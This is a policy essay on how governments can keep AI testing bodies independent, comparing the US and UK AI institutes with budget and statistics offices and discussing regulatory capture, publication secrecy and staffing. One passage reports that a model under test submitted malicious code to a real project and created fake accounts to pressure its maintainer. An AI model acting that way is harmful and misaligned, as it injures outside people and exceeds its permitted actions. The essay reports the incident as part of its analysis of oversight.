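Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 26 June Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August with a U.S. Senate letter (2026) asking six senior officials which agencies judge a model's risks and what part the center plays. They also raised concerns about the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department had cited a national security concern without disclosing it, and the senators wrote that officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Outsiders could not judge whether that finding justified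 the restriction.

Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to explain by 1 September why the administration had blocked the center's reports and removed its directors. He also asked about missing documents on the center's testing agreements. Transformer had reported that in May the department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

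In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna also cited press reports that the latest assessments of these models left this subject out. He had little to hold the department to, because "as appropriate" lets its officials decide what to publish.

A member of the minority party can ask questions, but the majority controls a committee's power to compel answers. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. She set a new deadline of 6 November, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

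People outside Congress have also had trouble getting information. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Only the participating companies could see it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public could not judge the benchmarks' quality or find out who was helping to shape them.

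The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

### The informal line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press, carried by ABC News, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The formal chain of command had not changed. The AP's sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

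Critics feared the White House would soften the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the center would gain prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

The center's recent history supports both readings. In June, cabinet members and White House staff dominated the decision about Anthropic's models, and the center's tests had little influence on it. Direct access to those people might have changed that. But White House officials also stopped the center's reports that month, and the new arrangement gives the White House more influence over the center's staff. The promise of money is less certain, because the president can request a larger budget but Congress has to provide it.

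Larger budget requests would be evidence of more influence, and so would officials citing the center's tests when they restrict or release a model. A loss of independence would be harder to see, because outsiders rarely learn that someone softened or withheld a report.

The informality is a problem under either reading because Lutnick is still formally responsible for the center, so Congress directs its questions to him even if someone else gives the instructions. Presidents of both parties have resisted letting close advisers testify, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff. A written order could at least name who may instruct the center and on what subjects.

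The British institute has an official channel to the prime minister, but no statute gives it the right to publish if he objects. When it wrote to Andy Burnham in November to warn that current safety methods were limited, his office published the letter.

### Three bodies whose publications the law protects

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances, a job the Treasury did until 2010. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it performs its duty, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The OBR must produce forecasts at least twice a year, publish its reports and lay them before Parliament.

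In September 2022 the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, bypassed this protection by announcing about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, although it had offered to prepare one. The act guaranteed two forecasts a year but let the government choose the dates. Within days the pound fell to a record low against the dollar and the government's borrowing costs jumped. The missing forecast was only one of the causes, but Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which lets the OBR begin a forecast itself if ministers announce a very large package without requesting one. An AI testing body would need the same right to start tests itself, or officials could avoid an unwelcome finding by never ordering the test.

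Under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, government departments must follow the UK Statistics Authority's code of practice for any figures the authority accredits. The code lets each department's chief statistician, rather than its minister, decide what a release contains and when it is published.

In December 2008 the prime minister's office and the Home Office released encouraging hospital figures on knife wounds before the statisticians considered them ready. The authority had not yet finished its code, so its chair, Michael Scholar, could only criticise the release publicly. He published a letter calling it "premature, irregular and selective", and the home secretary apologised to the House of Commons. Selective release is a danger for the American center too. If it can publish results only for foreign models, even accurate reports will mislead readers about where the risks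 lie.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) belongs to the legislature, so the president cannot instruct or dismiss its director. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the CBO, where practicable, to estimate the cost of almost every bill that a committee approves. The act also gives the public access to much of the office's data, with exceptions for secret and confidential material.

In March 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and had chosen the CBO's director. In May the House passed a revised bill before the CBO had finished its new estimate. The law protected the CBO's right to report but did not require legislators to wait for the report. In July some Republicans tried to abolish the CBO division that estimates the cost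 of bills, but the House rejected the proposal by more than two to one.

The table compares who holds the four powers over these bodies and the American center.

| Power | American center | OBR | Statistics Authority | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and dismiss the head | Commerce Secretary; the White House has reportedly intervened | Chancellor, with the consent of a Commons committee | The Crown, on the government's advice | Leaders of both chambers appoint; either chamber can dismiss |
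| Set the work programme | Commerce Department and NIST | OBR, within its statutory duties | Its own board | The 1974 act and requests from committees |
| Clear publications | White House officials paused model reports in June 2026 | OBR | The National Statistician, for the national statistics office | CBO |
| Receive findings first | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Treasury, which sees drafts | Since 2017, generally nobody outside the national statistics office | Congress, often together with the public |

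The American center had a much weaker protection, which was the Commerce Department's promise, in its scientific integrity policy, not to suppress, delay or alter scientific findings. That promise was in force in June 2026 and did not prevent the halt. The department deleted it on 19 August, along with a commitment to independent review, according to a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026) to Lutnick.

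The letter was mainly about census and economic figures, but the policy covers the whole department. Senator Wyden (2026), a Democrat who objected to the same change, named NIST among the bodies that people rely on for unbiased data. The department wrote the policy itself, so it could remove the promise without a vote in Congress.

The House Science Committee's bill would let the center's director publish evaluations. This permission would probably not have stopped the June instruction, since the director's superiors could have told the director not to publish. A clause modelled on the OBR's would require the director to publish by a set date and bar other officials from changing the text.

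The comparison with budget offices is limited because the law entitles the OBR and the CBO to government data, while AI companies let the center test unreleased models voluntarily. A company that expected the center to publish everything might stop submitting models. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the duty to publish only to models already on the market, which testers can pay to use. The center could then publish its pre-release findings when the developer releases the model.

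### What has to stay secret?

Some findings would help attackers, such as working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), jailbreaks that still succeed and instructions for making a pathogen. Testers also have to protect intelligence about real attackers and companies' trade secrets. They have to keep some of their own test questions private too, because developers could train a model on published ones.

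Overall scores are usually safer to publish because a reader can't learn from them how to carry out an attack. For example, the Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 attempts, while leading models managed it 20 times on average. Kimi K3 also completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

Foreign spies can learn from a high score alone that an unreleased American model is worth stealing. This reason for withholding scores is much weaker when anyone can download and test the model, which may partly explain why the center kept publishing on Chinese models.

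One solution is a public report with a classified annex. The five senators suggested a similar format in August for the administration's reply to their questions. But the executive usually decides what goes into the annex. In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to release a summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. It then spent eight months arguing with the CIA and the White House over deletions, and the full report of more than 6,000 pages is still secret. An AI law could require the public part to list every test in the annex by subject and date, so that readers would at least know what was missing.

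Legislators who may see secret material can check whether deletions from a body's reports are justified. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does this for the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports and has no deadline for clearing them. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He cleared it only after the December election, and the committee published it in July 2020.

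Legislators in this position also cannot tell voters what they have learned. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" by the government's secret interpretation of a surveillance law. He could not explain why, and the public found out only through a leak two years later.

Delayed release works better when a problem can be fixed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. A testing body could likewise publish a jailbreak after it was repaired or on a fixed date, whichever came first. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to give written reasons to a committee with access to secrets. In June 2026, by contrast, the center stopped publishing because of one instruction with no public end date.

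Delaying publication helps less when people can download the model. The center noted in its GLM-5.2 assessment that users who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall their copies. A delay can still give the owners of vulnerable software time to protect themselves. The center published its assessment 31 days after the model's release.

### Who checks the testers?

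A body that tests dangerous abilities can cause harm itself. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test at the British institute submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and it and Anthropic each published a review in October.

Both reviewers knew the test well, but the institute had run it and Anthropic had built the model. An outside investigator would have had less reason to be lenient with either organization.

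*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organisations training or evaluating AI agents contact those affected by such incidents, notify the government and share information publicly. But the practices are voluntary, and the center helped to write them. When a government body runs the test, notifying the government may mean little more than telling its own superiors.

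Older institutions offer better models for outside review. Since 1959 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have convened panels of outside experts to assess NIST's laboratories. The OBR's founding act requires an external review of its work at least every five years. Similar reviews could examine whether an AI body's tests measure what they are supposed to.

Reviewers can judge how much weight to give test results only if they see the methods. The Kimi K3 testers disclosed that their overall cyber score came from a single benchmark and that nobody was defending the simulated network, so other experts can discount the results. If the benchmark were classified, only experts with clearance could do this.

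Serious accidents need a quicker response. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its budget forecast available online before the chancellor's speech. Members of its oversight board investigated with help from an outside cybersecurity expert and published their report within a week. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day. The OBR could answer for a serious mistake without giving ministers control of its forecasts. An AI body would need investigators who were more independent of it, with security clearance and a right to see both the body's records and the developer's.

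## Which arrangements make capture by AI companies more likely?

A testing body that is protected from ministers can still be captured by the companies whose models it tests. AI safety bodies look unusually exposed to this, because a few companies build the leading models and decide whether American and British testers may examine them before release. Several governments have also put their testers in ministries whose main job is to help the economy grow.

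### How an industry gains influence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise, unlike millions of people who each have a little at stake. Suppose a testing rule costs five AI developers $50 million a year each and gives 100 million people a benefit worth $5 a year each. The rule is worth having because it brings $500 million of benefits a year for $250 million. But each developer could sensibly spend millions of dollars a year to defeat it, while none of the people who benefit has a reason to spend more than $5 a year defending it.

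Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found signs of this imbalance in a 2006 study of more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. The businesses may have sent better evidence, so the study does not prove capture. Scattered interests also win sometimes. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite a 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's objections after news reports about Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State.

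AI companies are sometimes the only interest group in the discussion. Participants in the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Consumer groups and academics had not read the framework, so they could hardly object to it.

AI companies do not always want the same thing, and they may not need to influence the testers. Transformer listed several business leaders among the people competing to influence President Trump over the June export controls on Anthropic's models. A company gains little by capturing testers if officials can ignore the test results, as officials seem to have done in that case.

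Regulators in complex fields also depend on companies for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty used a mathematical model to show that this dependence can lead to decisions that favor an industry, even when officials want only to serve the public. Moss and Carpenter point out that dividing oversight among several agencies could worsen the problem, because each agency would have less expertise of its own. The United States takes that risk by dividing model testing between the center and the security agencies.

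AI testers need the companies' permission as well as their information. Unlike a bank examiner, who can demand a bank's records, a tester who relies on consent has a reason to be lenient with this year's model to keep access to next year's. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the British institute after it found vulnerabilities in their models, which is reassuring so far. But companies usually welcome such findings because they can fix the flaws before attackers use them. A finding that delayed a profitable release for months would strain the relationship much more.

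Career incentives are a less visible source of capture. An official who hopes to join a company may avoid offending it. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general described an offshore safety inspector who examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, and reported no violations. The platforms may have complied with the rules, but nobody could rely on his reports.

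Officials can also adopt the industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Many AI testers share degrees, former employers and friends with the researchers whose models they examine. This shared background helps them understand the models, but it also makes it harder for them to notice assumptions that everyone in the field shares.

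### What would prove capture?

People often allege capture after a disaster, and often on thin evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for such claims. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused a good part of it.

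Some famous examples fail this test. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it only shows what one interested party expected. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

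The evidence so far also does not show that capture by AI companies explains the White House's June 2026 order to stop the American center's reports. The center published less about American models, which may have suited their developers, but nobody has shown that a developer asked for this. Political control explains the order at least as well as capture does.

It is also unclear what public interest standard the center should be judged against. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the intent of an agency's statute as the standard, and ask whether companies had moved the agency away from it. The American center and the British institute have no statute, so a critic must rely on ministers' speeches and founding papers, which the next minister can replace. A clear legal purpose would make capture easier to detect, though it might not prevent it.

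Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if companies reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without any, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or with a new agency. An AI testing body with no power over companies could still be strongly captured if its lenient reports persuaded governments to worry less about a dangerous model.

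The requirement of intent is more debatable. If testers and developers share a blind spot because they trained in the same laboratories, nobody planned it, so it is not capture by this definition. It could still do the public the same harm. The standard is good for judging whether an existing agency has been captured, but people designing a new agency can reasonably guard against a risk before anyone has proved it.

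### Should one body both promote and police an industry?

The usual remedy for capture is to separate the officials who promote an industry from those who regulate it. Governments have tried this after failures in nuclear power and offshore drilling, with mixed results.

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics were complaining that its safety rules were too weak to prevent or contain a serious accident. In small-scale tests of an emergency cooling system, the water had failed to reach the reactor core, and at public hearings in 1972 some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about its cooling standards. Congress split the commission in 1974. One new agency took over development and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety (Carrigan 2012, *Structured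 to Fail?*).

Five years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of the old promotional attitude. This was unsurprising, since Congress had moved the safety staff to a new agency without changing who they were or how they worked. The regulator became much stricter after the accident. Its critics now complain instead that a body responsible only for safety has no reason to care about the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission statement so that its rules would not unnecessarily limit those benefits.

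Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency sat inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power. It also found that in 1993 another safety body was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and asked the operators to write the case against it. The operators' trade federation had lobbied to delay or soften new rules. The commission called this regulatory capture. Its evidence comes closer than most to Carpenter and Moss's standard because it documented what the industry did as well as how the industry benefited.

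The Japanese reform went further than the American one. Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. It sits under the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make safety decisions without instructions from ministers. The authority took on most of the old agency's staff, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority also wrote stricter standards and applied them to existing plants. No reactor ran in Japan from September 2013 until August 2015. In 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, at a plant that might stand above an active fault.

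The Japanese regulator clearly became tougher, but its new structure doesn't account for all of the change. Parliament changed the rules, the staff's career paths and the structure at the same time, and after Fukushima the public would have punished a lenient regulator under any structure.

### The offshore regulator that came apart and went back together

The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. Within weeks the Interior Department announced it would split the service into three. The service was already notorious because a 2008 investigation had found employees accepting gifts from oil companies and having sexual relationships with people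 who worked for them.

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, thinks this story is misleading. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reported his argument that most of the misconduct took place in the revenue unit, whose staff were separate from the safety regulators and worked in a different part of the country. But the safety side had problems too, including the inspector who negotiated a job while inspecting platforms.

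Carrigan also showed that much of the pressure to drill came from elected politicians. By his count, the service's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. Presidents of both parties wanted more drilling, and by early 2010 polls showed that the public put economic growth ahead of environmental protection. Officials who went easy on the industry were therefore doing roughly what voters and their representatives seemed to want, which makes it hard to show that the industry had captured them.

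In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan found that the split changed little about how the staff responsible for leasing, revenue and safety worked together. Congressional interest also faded quickly, from 13 hearings on offshore regulation in 2010 to three in 2012.

The Interior Department largely reversed the split in July 2026. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put leasing and safety back into one bureau but kept revenue collection separate. The department argued that two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems, that the safety rules written since 2010 remained in force, and that companies' operational failures had caused the 2010 disaster. The offshore industry's trade association told the Associated Press (carried by Newsday) that the overlap had caused inconsistencies and delays. The environmental group NRDC, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine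 Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, replied that an independent commission had blamed dangerous conflicts of interest between leasing and safety. Both explanations can be true, since a better regulator might have caught the company's mistakes.

Seven weeks after the order, the new bureau's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, an oil services company (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. Critics of the merger had feared this kind of move, though it does not show that he favoured anyone.

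An interior secretary made the original split by administrative order, so a later secretary could undo it the same way. The nuclear reforms, which legislatures enacted in both countries, have lasted longer.

### Do regulators with several missions perform worse?

Carrigan tested the general claim using the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about the same after he allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings. The Cato Institute, reviewing his later book, reported that the mixed agencies scored 32 per cent lower than agencies that only regulated and 17 per cent lower than agencies that did no regulation.

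The mixed agencies' scores on different kinds of work weaken this evidence for separation. If promotion had crowded out regulation, these agencies should have done worse at regulation than at their other work, but they scored 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on the rest. They seem to have struggled to do several things at once, rather than routinely sacrificing safety. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, also found that agencies performed worse the more programmes they ran.

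The scores measure whether an agency met its own goals, so an agency that set goals its industry liked could score well. The budget office also gave higher marks to agencies with more conservative leanings, under a conservative president. Even so, the results suggest that the 27 duties in the draft Great American AI Act could be a problem for the American center even if none conflicted.

Carrigan concluded that combining missions can still be better than dividing them when the work needs close coordination. For example, Federal Reserve officials argued after the 2008 financial crisis that supervising banks gave them information they needed to set interest rates. The American center could make a similar case, because its staff write technical standards with companies and can learn from that work how the companies build their models.

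The center's role as industry's main contact in government is harder to defend, because an official who must keep companies happy may not want to publish an unwelcome test result. Moving the center might not solve this. Britain has put testing and support for the AI industry in separate departments, but the same minister, Kanishka Narayan, is responsible for both. Letting the head of testing decide what to report, without approval from anyone responsible for growth, would help more.

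### When a company checks itself

In 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed most of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duty to promote air travel. But when the FAA later approved the Boeing 737 MAX, it still relied on manufacturers to do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

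Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about this change. Those officials let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

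Some Boeing employees legally acted for the FAA when they did checks, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA delegates checks to manufacturers because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself, and flying became far safer during the decades when manufacturers did much of the checking. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the checks, made manufacturers disclose important safety information and banned them from interfering with those employees. The FAA took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began returning some of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

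AI developers do most of the testing of their own models, and government testers examine the version a developer gives them. A developer could change the model or its safeguards afterwards, much as Boeing changed its software, and the testers might never find out. Access agreements should therefore require companies to report significant changes before release and let the testers repeat their tests.

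### What do critics say about AI?

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early attempt to study capture in AI. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions about how companies influence policy, and the study did not try to measure whether that influence changed any particular decision.

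Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that AI companies can use safety work itself to capture regulators. When companies develop their own evaluations and present them as the answer to public concerns, they can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. A government testing body partly protects against this, but only if it designs its own tests. A body that mostly reran the developers' tests would give those tests official approval.

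Other critics fear strict rules more than weak ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to make AI safe will turn for advice to the dominant companies, which know the most. The resulting rules may burden the dominant companies' competitors. If testing a model cost $5 million, a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the test, while one with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

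Size thresholds reduce this problem, and voluntary testing by a publicly funded body avoids most of it, so the objection is stronger against a licensing system than against a testing institute. Moss and Carpenter also think that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, could also steer a central regulator to protect their own work.

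Some critics also say that a like-minded research community, rather than the industry, has too much influence on AI safety bodies. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at the American center, is a prominent member of the community that studies catastrophic risks from AI. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that some NIST staff objected to his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with such risks, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The same donors often support the researchers, the advocates and the journalists who cover them. Transformer, a publication that has argued for a stronger center, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much AI safety research.

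Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can also capture an agency, so claims of activist capture should meet the same standard of proof as claims of industry capture. Shared beliefs and donors are not enough to prove it, and the experts may simply be right about the risks. In Britain, ministers rather than researchers announced the narrower focus on security in 2025. Still, a body that recruits from one small community is likely to examine the risks that community already worries about. Specialists in fraud, medicine or older kinds of software failure would probably notice different problems.

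### Barkow's safeguards

Making an agency independent of politicians can leave companies as the strongest influence on it. Elected politicians sometimes push back against an industry on the public's behalf. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected how the US mine safety agency enforced its rules, beyond the industry's own influence, and that the agency became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. An AI body cut off from politicians would lose that pressure while remaining in regular contact with the companies.

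The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that designers should worry less about who can dismiss an agency's head and more about how to offset one-sided pressure from industry. Her safeguards include secure funding, limits on the jobs officials can hold before and after government, protection from interference by other agencies, a role for state governments in enforcement, and the ability to produce and publicise information.

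Some of the best evidence concerns the role of the states. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws against abusive mortgages. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar later found that these banks then made more risky loans in the states that had such laws. The state laws had been limiting risky lending when the federal regulator was lenient. The draft Great American AI Act would override many state AI laws, so if companies captured the American center, fewer other officials could act.

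Publicity also seems to make capture less likely. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting pattern on an issue after investigative journalists had written about it. A testing body can give journalists facts that companies would rather keep quiet, but only if it is allowed to publish them. As long as the American center reports only on Chinese models, it gives the public little to use in a dispute with an American developer.

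Secure funding has a weaker record, because a hostile director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declined to request the money. Evidence that an agency's own expertise protects it from capture comes mostly from case studies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that oversees gun dealers, and found that the health agencies were more independent of their industries and had built up more scientific competence. They also had more public support, so competence may not be the main reason for their independence. Kwak's proposal for official "devil's advocates", who would argue against an agency's usual view, is cheap enough to try in an AI body, but there is even less evidence that it works.

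All these safeguards work best when legislators adopt them at the start. Bagley, in *Agency Hygiene*, replied to Barkow that Congress might take a very long time to reform an agency that an industry had already captured. He proposed an executive body to look for and document capture, with procedures that pushed Congress to respond. He also suggested that the executive should have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress objected. For the American center, a legislative auditor such as the Government Accountability Office would be a safer choice, because an investigator who worked for the president might hesitate to report that the president's advisers had helped an AI company.

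## Can a government body hire and keep people who understand advanced AI?

A testing body without its own experts has to rely on what AI companies say their models can do. But people who could check those claims usually earn far more by building models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that technical workers at the top companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. No government pays close to that, yet the British institute, the American center and the EU's AI Office have all hired some well-regarded researchers.

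### What the three bodies offer

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Less than a third of the British total, so probably fewer than 80 | More than 140 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Unclear | Most of the 40 or more people in the safety unit |
| Advertised pay | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | $121,785–$197,200 | About $55,000–$120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
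| Who can apply | Potentially any nationality | Normally US citizens | EU citizens |
| How it hires | Research interview and technical assessment | "Direct hire", without the usual ranking of candidates | General EU entry test, then interview |

The British salaries come from the AI Security Institute's September 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. The American salaries come from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The EU staff numbers come from a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some accounts give the British institute only about 100 employees, probably because they count just the technical staff.

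The top advertised salaries in Britain and the United States are almost the same, so pay does not explain why the British institute is more than three times as large as the American center. The budgets explain more, since fifty specialists at $200,000 a year each, including benefits, would take $10 million, or two-thirds of the American center's budget this year.

The British institute pays up to £145,000 by adding a technical allowance to a civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The government pays pension contributions only on the base, so this costs less than an ordinary salary of the same total. Ministers did not need an act of Parliament to set this up.

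Even the British institute could not afford to match the AI companies' pay. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost about £74 million a year, more than the institute's entire 2025–26 funding of £66 million. It has to offer something else, and its job adverts mention early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and influence on government. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave as one reason that coordination was important and under-resourced.

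Some people seem willing to turn down much higher pay to work in government. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many of the lab's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a team there that tries to break through models' safeguards. An American without a European passport could not take the equivalent job in Brussels.

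The EU AI Office has other staffing problems. In 2025 its safety unit had no head, and the office still had no lead scientific adviser months after applications for that job had closed. Hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. At least two staff members moved to the British institute. Officials also felt pressure to balance the nationalities of staff across the 27 member states, which further reduced the choice of specialists.

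The AI Office's compliance and safety units together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027 if the budget allows. That would bring the total to about 111, compared with the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for. Recruits must know two EU languages and pass a general entry test. The Commission offers them one-year contracts that it can extend to six years at most, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

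The American center can hire more quickly than most federal offices because the government has recognised a severe shortage of candidates and lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants. But its jobs are less secure. NIST warns applicants that they may have to serve a one-year trial, after which their employment ends unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Reported dismissals at NIST in February 2025 threatened its AI safety institute because most of the institute's staff were still on probation.

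### Who has left, and did it matter?

Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member of the British institute, left in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as director in autumn 2025 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to the prime minister. Jade Leung had given up her full-time post as chief technology officer two months earlier.

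Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute had been his favourite job, but he was leaving for family reasons to return to California and start a non-profit. The 80,000 Hours podcast later introduced him as chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI. The interviewer, Tom Reed, had worked on pre-deployment testing at the institute before moving to a think tank.

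None of these people is known to have left for an AI developer. But they are the most prominent people to leave, and less well-known testers may have gone elsewhere. Losing testers could matter more than a change of director, because testers know how to run the tests.

The American center lost Elizabeth Kelly, Collin Burns and Chris Fall as directors within about eighteen months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then had to run the center alongside the rest of NIST. In October, a White House official said, according to Reuters, that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leadership closer to decisions on AI. But moving three senior officials to the White House could take experienced managers away from a small testing team.

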